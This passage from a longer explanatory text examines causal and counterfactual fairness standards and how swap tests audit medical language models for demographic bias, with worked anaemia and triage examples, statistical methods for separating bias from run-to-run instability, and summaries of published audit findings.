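If she had been a man, her level would have been 14.0, which is above the male limit of 13. She isn't anaemic either way, so the program treated her fairly by this standard.

The label swap went wrong because it compared her with someone whose background term is different. A man whose level is 12.5 has a background term of −2.5, so he is much further below the average for his sex than she is for hers. Kusner and colleagues show the same problem in a general form. If *X* = *A* + *U* and a system's answer is *λU*, the answer is counterfactually fair because it depends only on the background term *U*. But the system has to calculate *U* as *X* − *A*, so changing *A* while holding *X* fixed changes the answer by *λ* times the difference between the two values of *A*.

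A system can also pass the label test and fail this one. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer overcharges these people even though it never sees anyone's race. In a simple linear model, adding race to the formula removes the overcharge. A single anaemia limit of 13 has the same defect, since it would label the woman anaemic at 12.5 but would have labelled her healthy as a man, when her level would have been 14.0.

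| Limits for women and men | Invariant to the label? | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | Yes | No |
| 12 and 13 | No | For her, yes; for women between 11.5 and 12, no |
| 12 and 13.5 | No | Yes |

Young and Matthews describe *EQUITRIAGE* as an application of counterfactual fairness, but they changed only the patient's gender and first name and kept the recorded pulse, blood pressure and medicines the same. They therefore tested invariance to the label, which is equivalent to counterfactual fairness when the attribute has no effect on the other facts in the description.

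### When the attribute made the patient ill

In the middle row of the table, a woman with a level of 11.7 is anaemic under the usual limits, but if she were a man, she would have had a level of 13.2 and no diagnosis. By the standard of counterfactual fairness, the program's diagnosis is unfair to her.

Whether it has depends on why women have less haemoglobin. Suppose hormones account for 1.0 of the 1.5 difference and iron lost through menstruation for the other 0.5. The iron loss causes a real deficiency, which doctors can treat. Lowering the women's limit by a further 0.5 would make the program counterfactually fair by classing that deficiency as normal. Critics say the race correction in spirometers classed damaged lungs as normal in the same way.

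The problem is worse when injustice tied to the attribute has made someone ill. A Black man might have a blood pressure of 145 that would have been 135 if he had been White and had never lived with racism. A clinic that treats everyone above 140 would treat him but not his White counterpart, so its rule isn't counterfactually fair. To make the rule counterfactually fair, the clinic would have to ignore the part of his illness that racism caused.

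Kusner and colleagues designed the standard for decisions where it makes more sense to discount the effects of prejudice than it does in medicine. In one of their examples, an employer's prejudice leaves an applicant without a job and so more likely to default on a loan, and they argue that the bank shouldn't hold this against him. This helps the applicant, but a doctor who disregarded an illness caused by prejudice would leave the patient untreated.

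The standard also relies on a model that nobody can fully check. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that its users must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider, for example whether the woman would have had the same diet and job if she had been a man. Even after they choose, different equations can fit the same data. If the background terms follow a symmetrical bell curve, a model in which men's haemoglobin is 15.0 − *U* predicts exactly the same distribution of levels among men, but in that model she would have had 16.0. This model is physiologically absurd, but no survey of blood tests could rule it out. Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations are generally unfalsifiable and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures.

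### Permitting some paths

Under path-specific fairness, an attribute may affect the answer through some causal pathways but not others. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as the effect of a sensitive attribute along certain causal pathways. Silvia Chiappa developed a counterfactual version in 2019, and others, including Plečko and Bareinboim, have since worked on similar causal criteria.

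The definition needs a way to change an attribute on one route and leave it alone on another. In the notation of *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) is the outcome if the attribute were *a* while an intermediate fact *M* had the value it would have had under *a*′. For example, *a* could be "man" and *M* the haemoglobin level the patient has as a woman. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the general requirement as

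*E*[*D*_Π(*a*′) | *W*] = *E*[*D* | *W*],

where *D* is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one, *W* is a chosen set of facts about the person, and Π is the set of forbidden paths. *D*_Π(*a*′) is the decision if the attribute changed to *a*′ along the forbidden paths only. In words, among people who share the facts *W*, changing the attribute along forbidden paths must not change the share who get a positive decision.

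When *W* includes everything observed, the other two standards are special cases of this one. It becomes counterfactual fairness if it forbids every path from the attribute to the decision. If it forbids only the direct arrow, every other fact keeps its actual value, so the standard becomes invariance to the label.

A diagram of the anaemia program could show three paths from sex to the diagnosis. Sex affects haemoglobin, which affects the diagnosis. Sex also determines which haemoglobin limit applies. The program might also have learned to give women's results less weight, which would be a direct effect of the word "woman". Only the first two paths are medically justified.

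A test of the forbidden path keeps the woman's haemoglobin at 12.5 and her limit at 12, and changes only the word "woman" to "man". The correct program reports no anaemia both times, so it passes. It also passes for the woman at 11.7, because it reports anaemia both times. A biased program might report anaemia in women only when they are at least 0.5 below their limit. At 11.7 it would report nothing for "woman" and anaemia for "man", so it would fail. Path-specific fairness therefore classifies both programs correctly.

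Separating fair from unfair effects depends mostly on how the causal diagram is drawn. If a single arrow runs from sex to the diagnosis, it combines the effect of sex on the choice of limit with the effect of prejudice. Forbidding that arrow would repeat the label swap's mistake of ruling out the choice of limit too, while permitting it would count the biased program as fair.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, have the modeller label variables as "resolving" or as proxies. A resolving variable is one whose influence the modeller accepts even though the attribute affects it, as haemoglobin is here. A proxy is one that should have no influence, such as a name. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) explains that the modeller can then either treat every path as suspect unless it runs through a resolving variable, or accept every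 path unless it runs through a proxy. For a clinical system, this choice determines whether a path that no researcher has studied is accepted. The first option is stricter and closer to the demand that a medical reason must justify any difference.

Effects along paths are often difficult to estimate from existing records. According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), the conditions that would guarantee a correct estimate fail in experiments on a standard dataset by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser. Estimating the direct path, at least, is easier for an auditor of a clinical AI system because she writes the input herself. She can describe the haemoglobin as "0.5 above the lower limit for the patient's sex" in both the female and male versions of a case. Changing only the sex label is then the right test, because the finding means the same thing for a woman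 and a man.

### A theorem about causal fairness rules

Even a standard that classifies individual cases well can lead to bad policies. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that many causal fairness rules, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, almost always lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", which means there is another available policy that every stakeholder prefers.

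The running example is a college that admits a limited number of applicants after seeing their race and test scores. Some stakeholders care mainly about how many students graduate, and others give more weight to diversity. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each of the causally fair policies produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some other policy available to the college.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

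- Each decision is yes or no, and a budget limits the share of people who can receive a yes.
- Stakeholders agree about which individuals are worth saying yes to, and about how people within each group rank. They may disagree about how much weight each group should get.
- The expected benefit of a yes varies smoothly across people, without large clusters who would benefit by exactly the same amount.
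- The result holds for "almost every" distribution of people. Exceptions exist, but they are as unlikely as drawing exactly 0.5 when picking a random number between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, an undominated policy must set a cut-off for each group and approve everyone whose expected benefit is above it. Nilforoshan and colleagues sketch the rest of the proof for a related rule about error rates. The fairness rule ties the groups' cut-offs together, so choosing one determines the others, and the budget determines that one, which leaves at most one candidate policy. A slight change in the distribution of people is enough to make that candidate unfair, so a policy can be both fair and undominated only by coincidence.

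A second theorem shows that, in some common settings, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness must give everyone the same chance, so a college would have to admit students by lottery and ignore their test scores. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so all those people must have the maximum chance too. If she might have had any test score, then everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance, and the same argument starting from that group shows that everyone in her own group must have it too.

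By the same reasoning, a laboratory would have to diagnose anaemia at random if a woman could have had any haemoglobin level had she been a man. The haemoglobin example avoids this because it assumes that everyone's level would shift by exactly 1.5. Nilforoshan and colleagues identify this exception, in which the attribute shifts every score by a constant and cut-offs that differ by the same constant are fair. They expect such exact shifts to be rare.

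The theorem does not cover invariance to the label, which is the version of path-specific fairness that forbids only the direct arrow from the label to the answer. Under that version, a patient's other findings are identical in the actual and imagined worlds. This exact match is one of the exceptions allowed by the theorem's phrase "almost every." Nilforoshan and colleagues also distinguish their causal rules from simply barring an attribute as an input.

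Label invariance has a drawback of its own when the attribute is relevant, as race is to the risk of diabetes. Leaving out an irrelevant attribute loses nothing, so the theorem is not a reason to stop requiring identical answers for the man with chest pain, provided that race has no bearing on how urgent his symptoms are.

The theorem also doesn't prove that causal fairness is never worth the loss it causes. It considers only stakeholders who judge a policy by who receives a favourable decision, which excludes anyone who also objects to race having an effect, whatever the outcome. There is some dispute about the size of the loss, too. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students, their two counterfactually fair models had errors 5% and 6% larger than a model that used all the variables, including race and sex. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual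 Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair model would be the most accurate one in an unbiased population, so part of such a loss may come from testing fair models on biased data. This argument is stronger for grades or loans than for haemoglobin, which a laboratory can measure without prejudice affecting the result.

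### Can anyone change only a patient's race?

Both causal standards use the idea of the same person in another group. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that applying this idea to race is a mistake. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up to find out how people in New York treat a White man. She grants that experimenters can get round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, as Murphy did, but objects that they then reduce race to its outward signs. On the view she defends, slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories, and being Black is largely a matter of having a certain position in a society with that history. If so, "the same man, but White, with all else fixed" doesn't describe anyone.

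Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams. Each arrow in a diagram must represent a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the others, a requirement known as modularity. They ask what it would mean to isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority. These practices are part of what Catholicism is, not results of being Catholic, so a diagram that separates them from being Catholic misdescribes the religion.

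Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. In a causal diagram, choice of department is an effect of sex that an analyst can hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, and part of what makes sex discrimination wrong.

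The objection is weak against the haemoglobin example, because the relevant part of sex is physical and hormones are a separate mechanism. It is much stronger against the example of the man whose blood pressure was 145. Nobody can say what his blood pressure would have been if he were White without deciding whether he would also have had different parents, lived on a different street and had a different job.

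A label in a text, however, is easy to change. Kusner and colleagues reply similarly, describing experiments that randomize names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. A swap test compares two answers that both exist, *f*(*x*, *a*) and *f*(*x*, *a*′), and these are well defined whatever race is. The test therefore doesn't require anyone to imagine a different life for the patient.

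In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in response that learning someone's race changes how people read everything else about that person. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two arrested men, one Black and one White, have no earlier arrests. If the prosecutor knows that police arrest Black men more often, the Black man's clean record may seem more surprising, and so more to his credit. Giving the two men the same record can therefore make them differ in how favorably the prosecutor views that record.

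Something similar could happen in triage. The man with chest pain has had it for two weeks. A reader who knows that Black patients have poorer access to care might infer that a Black man waited because he couldn't get an appointment, and that a White man who waited as long had milder symptoms. The same description would then be different evidence about how ill each man is. If a model treated the Black version as more urgent for this reason, the swap test would correctly show that the label changed the answer, but not whether the change was unjustified.

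Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who run such experiments to state and defend their view of which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, but they don't conclude that the experiments are pointless. A vignette writer can do part of this by removing the ambiguity. If both versions say that the man waited because the pain always went away when he rested, the delay no longer suggests different things about the two patients.

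Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed but think causal tests of its effects can still be valid. They compare race to a colour. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson disc because the disc is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change the disc from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, yet redness still explains the pecking. In their view, a change of race likewise always consists of changes in more specific things, and race causes an outcome if those changes do.

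Audits of the same model can give different results because different signs of race or gender may affect its answers differently. Young and Matthews found that Gemini-3-Flash undertriaged women and men equally often when only the stated gender was changed, but undertriaged women more often when the first name was changed too. An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have missed this, so a claim that gender doesn't affect a system has to specify which signs of gender the auditor changed.

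## Telling a demographic effect from a model's ordinary instability

Premise 4 of the argument is that the attribute caused the answer to change. A flip alone can't show this, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model puts the man with chest pain at level 2 in 90% of runs and at level 3 in the other 10%. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree 18% of the time, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An auditor who described him as White in one version of the prompt and Black in the other would find a flip rate of about 18% even if race had no effect on the model.

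The instability floor is the rate at which a model's answers change between identical runs. If there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability *p*, the floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when the answer never varies and reaches its maximum of 50% when the two answers are equally likely.

### How much answers vary between identical runs

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the instability floor for a clinical agent, a language model that takes a case through several stages from triage to prescribing and paperwork. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing the wording, and compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with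 controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for urging caution, and that vagueness may explain some of the 17.9%.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it pick the most probable next word every time. This removed all variation in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but repeated runs of a model on a company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Earlier research traced such differences to rounding that depends on which other requests a server is processing. Testing at temperature zero can also misrepresent a program that hospitals run at a higher temperature. A word that lowers the probability of level 2 from 51% to 49% would affect about one run in 50 in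 normal use, but at temperature zero it would change the answer every time.

Young and Matthews ran all five models in *EQUITRIAGE* at temperature zero, but measured the instability floor for only one, Gemini-3-Flash, at 0.4%. The floor seems to be much higher for Nemotron-3-Super, the model with the 43.8% flip rate. When they removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, which should have made the versions identical, Nemotron still gave different triage levels in 63.5% of pairs. The shortened prompt contained less information, so 63.5% isn't the floor for the full prompt, but instability could account for most or all of the 43.8%.

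A higher flip rate can be weaker evidence of an effect. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), an audit outside medicine, found that one model changed 5.4% of its answers after a swap and 1.3% on reruns. Another changed 10.9% after a swap and 9.0% on reruns, so its flip rate was twice as high but only slightly above its rerun rate.

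### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Suppose a model chooses level 2 with probability *p* for the White version of a case and *q* for the Black version. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is the average of the two versions' floors plus (*q* − *p*)², so a small difference between *p* and *q* barely raises the flip rate.

For example, if *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, the floors are 50% and 48%. They average 49%, and the effect adds 0.1² = 1%, so the flip rate is 50%, the same as the floor for the White version. An auditor who compared the flip rate with that floor would detect no demographic effect, even though Black patients get the more urgent level ten percentage points less often.

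The direction of the flips does reveal the gap. In 1,000 pairs, only the White version would get level 2 in about 300 (0.5 × 0.6), and only the Black version would in about 200 (0.4 × 0.5). If race had no effect, the 500 flips would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split this uneven would be by chance, which here is a tiny probability.

Young and Matthews found similar flip rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 (12.0%) and Mistral-Small-3.2 (12.7%). But when DeepSeek's answer flipped, the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man, while Mistral's flips went almost equally in both directions. When they removed the name, age and gender, DeepSeek's flip rate was almost unchanged at 11.9%, but the ratio fell to 1.00.

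Counting how many decisions change in each direction can still miss effects that cancel out across cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an effect that raised the probability of a decision by ten percentage points in every case. McNemar's test, which compares these counts, detected it in 94% of simulations with 300 cases and 44% with 100. When the effect raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the rest, the test detected it in only 5% of simulations, even with 300 cases. To find such effects, an auditor has to run each version of each case many times.

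### Comparing a swap with a harmless rewording

Swapping a patient's demographics also changes the wording of the prompt, and even trivial edits can change a language model's answer. Rerunning the identical prompt doesn't measure this effect of wording, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that auditors should compare each swap with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

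One study started with 919 medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a small DeepSeek model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. A difference that small could easily be chance (*P* = 0.27). For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but an auditor who hadn't measured the effect of paraphrasing would report the full 7.4% as the effect of gender.

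The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues asked the model Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as they increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%. They therefore measured how much of the text each swap changed and had another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the case by nearly the same amount. In one case, about a 28-year-old woman whose arms ache after she sneezes, the swap changes one word or symbol, and the paraphrase changes one word, calling the ache "fairly" intense instead of "somewhat" intense.

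For each case, Yang and colleagues then subtract the change after the paraphrase from the change after the swap. They use a paired *t*-test to check whether the average difference is above zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some cases are so close that almost any edit could change the model's answer, and the subtraction largely removes this effect.

Flip rates are a crude way to measure the change. If a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the likeliest answer is still "yes", so usually nothing flips. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does detect the shift. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

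½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and in this example it is about 0.02. In simulations with a known effect, this measure was far better than flip rates at detecting moderate effects. But it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release, and it doesn't suit long written replies.

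A paraphrase used to set the baseline can accidentally change the medical meaning, for instance by making a symptom sound worse. That raises the baseline and can hide a real demographic effect.

### Two earlier findings, retested

MedPerturb is a set of medical cases whose developers reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 cases with two Llama models from 2024. Edits to the cases swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or made the language more colourful. Each model answered three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as tests.

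Two models, three questions, four edits and five statistical measures gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender.

Comparing the edits with reruns alone gave a different result. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did. These included the gender swap on two questions in the larger model. In 12 of the 14, the effect did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A swap that changes answers more than rerunning does still has an effect, but it is uncertain whether the patient's gender mattered or whether any edit of that size would have done the same.

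Yang and colleagues also retested Q-Pain, a set of pain cases on which earlier researchers had found that the 2019 model GPT-2 disadvantaged Asian men in particular. They used 50 cases to compare eight groups, defined by race and sex, in 28 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly after correction, and in four of them a paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of refusing treatment.

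This casts doubt on the original finding but doesn't refute it. Two effects can both be significant without being the same size, and general sensitivity to wording doesn't explain why three of the five differences went against Asian men. A separate analysis of male patients tested the direction of the effect and found that, measured against paraphrases, neither GPT-2 nor two newer models refused treatment to Black or Asian patients significantly more than to White patients. But the analysis used only 50 cases, so it could have missed a modest gap.

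### Checking that the method can find bias

Yang and colleagues checked whether the method found so few effects because it was too strict. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the paraphrase baseline.

In a harder check, two Qwen3 models had to name each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Earlier research gave good reason to expect the models to associate men with the higher-status job. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% chance into 38%. The method detected this bias clearly, even though the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline. The models were usually so confident that a shift this size rarely changed their answer.

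Detecting a small effect can also require a lot of data. In a second set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's extra flips were no longer statistically significant, although the bias still appeared in the probability measures. MedPerturb has only 100 cases, so a similar gender effect could have gone undetected there.

### When an audit finds no effect

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to determine how small an effect their audit could detect. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, mostly about hiring, lending and medical triage, and used names to signal race and gender. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test for this reversal before collecting data, and the reversal did not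 appear. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but their estimate for a gap of 0.10 had a margin of error that included zero. The smallest gap they could reliably detect in the rankings was 0.23 positions, more than three times the 0.067 reported in the aid study. The rankings therefore can't rule out a triage gap as large as the aid study's. The ratings were much more precise and did rule out an advantage that large.

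The triage cases came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), which describes its triage results as weaker than those for hiring or lending. Expert agreement on the triage answers was only 67%, and the task required a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate, whereas real triage assigns a priority.

An audit's design can also affect its results. Candidates whom Vohra and Ravikiran listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one they found. In another part of the study, new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. The cause was a scheduling mistake that had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the effect nearly vanished when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found that reordering the answer options in non-medical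 bias tests changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

An auditor can conclude that an effect is negligible only by showing that every plausible value is small. Young and Matthews did this for pain ratings, where all group differences were equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. They describe their opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none" because their first experiment on opioid decisions couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

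Even a clear effect may be medically justified. Yang and colleagues' method doesn't determine whether it is, because it measures only how sensitive a model is to an attribute.

### What a swap test should report

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a reporting procedure built around the instability floor. Together with the problems found in the other audits, it suggests that a sound swap test should report at least:

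- the exact words that changed, including any names, and the medical grounds for treating the attribute as irrelevant
- the model's version, settings and test dates, with settings that match the system patients will encounter
- the flip rate for each kind of decision, beside the floor for both versions and the flip rate for matched paraphrases
- the number of flips in each direction, with a test of whether the split could be chance
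- the estimated size of the effect, its margin of error, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect
- the number of comparisons, which of them the auditor planned in advance, and any correction for testing so many
- whether the result holds when the answer options or patients appear in a different order

To measure the floor, which is how often answers change when an identical case is rerun, an auditor might run both versions of 1,000 cases ten times each, which takes 20,000 runs instead of 2,000. An auditor who can't do that many can still run each version once and use McNemar's test to check whether the flips favor one direction, because the test doesn't require an estimate of the floor.

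## What swap tests of medical language models have found

Published swap tests of medical language models seem to contradict each other, largely because the auditors changed different patient details and asked the models to make different decisions. One test found that nine models recommended mental health assessments far more often for homeless and transgender patients than for others with the same symptoms. Another found no reliable difference in pain treatment by race or sex across 24 model set-ups.

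### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The largest audit came from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

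*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of these effects in an earlier version of the study, which used 24 versions of each of 500 cases and collected 432,000 answers. For each version, a model decided whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

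The effects on urgency were small. Across the nine models, describing a patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the share rated urgent by an average of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Only two models showed a significant difference when tested individually. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, rated Black patients urgent about five percentage points more often than patients with no stated background.

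Income had a clearer effect on testing in some models. The models chose a level of testing, from no tests through blood tests and X-rays to advanced imaging. Qwen-2-72B's average choice was 0.22 steps higher for high-income patients than for control patients, equivalent to moving about one patient in five up a step.

Omar and colleagues didn't measure how much the models' answers varied between identical runs. This matters less than it would if they had reported flip rates, because they compared averages over thousands of answers, and random variation mostly cancels out in an average. A bigger problem is that they compared each group with a control version that stated no background, so an apparent effect of being Black could partly be an effect of mentioning race at all. This problem largely doesn't apply to the income result, because testing was higher for rich patients and lower for poor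 ones than for the same control.

### Mental health assessments

The largest effects by far were on mental health. Across the nine models, labeling a patient as homeless, transgender, gay or lesbian, or bisexual raised the share of patients recommended for an assessment by 2.5 to 32 percentage points. A later paper, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives the published figure for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as six to seven times the rate in "other groups", without specifying them. Both figures could describe the same result. If models recommended an assessment for 6% of control patients and 38% of patients with the label, the second rate would be 32 points higher than the first and a little over six times as high.

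GPT-4o often justified these recommendations on the grounds that such patients are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors tend to overlook it. That could be a medical reason, since depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, and a clinic might reasonably screen them more often. But two physicians reviewed cases in which at least five of the nine models had changed their answer, including that of a 45-year-old whose back hurt after lifting a heavy box, and found no clinical reason for an assessment.

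The label "heterosexual" had a similar effect in some cases. In four of the five examples Omar and colleagues list, the models also recommended an assessment for the patient described as heterosexual, a label that suggests no added risk. Mentioning sexual orientation at all may therefore have caused part of the effect, but it can't have caused all of it, because LGBTQIA+ patients received more recommendations than heterosexual patients overall.

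The researchers then questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its recommendations, and it withdrew 24. They took this as evidence that the patient's background had influenced the original answers too much. This evidence is weak because a chatbot may also withdraw a sound answer when challenged.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports the same pattern in another specialty, based on 136,000 responses from ten models. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for the control group, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients.

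### Exam questions with a story attached

Every question in FairMedQA has a correct answer, so the benchmark can show whether a model becomes less accurate when the patient's background changes. Young and Matthews report that in its newest results, twelve models had accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. In the first version, Xiao and colleagues tested five models and found gaps ranging from about 10 points for GPT-4.1 to more than 28 for the worst model.

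These gaps reflect both the label and a background story added to each variant. One language model wrote the story, another worked it into the case, and a third, GPT-4o-mini, answered the question. If the story didn't affect GPT-4o-mini's answer, it could be revised up to two times. The benchmark therefore over-represents stories that had already misled a model.

Xiao and colleagues compared their results with those from an older benchmark, Counterfactual Patient Variations, which changes only the label. GPT-4o's accuracy gap between male and female patients was 1.5 points on the older benchmark and 14.1 on theirs. Its gap between White and Black patients was 4.2 and 18.7 points, respectively. The benchmarks contain different questions, but a difference this large suggests that the stories account for most of the gap.

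A story about poverty might lower a model's accuracy because the model treats poor patients worse, or because a long irrelevant passage distracts it. The story about a wealthy patient is also irrelevant but may be less distracting. An auditor could separate these explanations by adding a third story of the same length on a topic such as the patient's hobbies. Until someone does, FairMedQA's gaps are weak evidence of how much accuracy drops when a note merely states a patient's income or race.

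Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a much simpler edit. They put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each of 150 medical exam questions, with six versions per question for different combinations of race and sex. Six models answered each version, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer to the original question.

That rate probably overstates the effect of race and sex. When the original question didn't open with the patient's age, the added sentence made the patient 45, even if the case was about a newborn. The same sentence also appeared before questions that weren't about a patient, such as one on how to interpret a lymphoma study. Purkayastha and colleagues call their method a stress test for this reason. Rewording alone could also account for many of the changes, since paraphrasing a single sentence changed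 14.1% of a small model's answers in an audit of similar exam questions.

### Sex and urgency

Young and Matthews collected 374,275 triage decisions for *EQUITRIAGE*. Their flip rates show how often a decision changed when the patient's gender and first name were changed. Combined with the direction of the flips, these rates can be used to estimate how often each version of the patient was worse off.

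| Model | Pairs that flipped | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | About 5% | About 5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | About 6% | About 6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

In 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek put the woman at the less urgent level about 44 more times than the man, and Gemini did so about 17 more times. Nemotron changed its answers far more often than either, but put the man at the less urgent level slightly more often. Young and Matthews also describe an earlier study of over 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a language model gave less severe scores about 2.1% more often when the same patient was described as female.

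An auditor who checked DeepSeek's triage levels against hospital admissions could easily have missed its bias, because the levels matched admission rates about equally well for women and men, with a gap of 0.013. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the flip rate in four of the five, and all five agreed less with the triage levels that hospital staff had assigned.

*EQUITRIAGE* averages over thousands of complaints, while *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* examines one set of symptoms in newer models: a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 96.7% of runs for a 25-year-old man and 6.7% for a 25-year-old woman. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65, the gap disappeared in all three models.

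The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For the men, they kept a tumour or other mass among the possible diagnoses. Sex is therefore relevant to the diagnosis, but this doesn't establish whether it should change the urgency.

Suppose 10 of every 100 young men with these symptoms have a mass. Suppose 10 young women also have one, but intracranial hypertension raises the number of women with the symptoms from 100 to 155. The risk of a mass is then 10% for a man and 10/155, or 6.5%, for a woman. A doctor who sends anyone with a risk above 2% to the emergency room should send both. Intracranial hypertension can also cause permanent loss of sight, so suspecting it is a poor reason to wait for an ordinary appointment.

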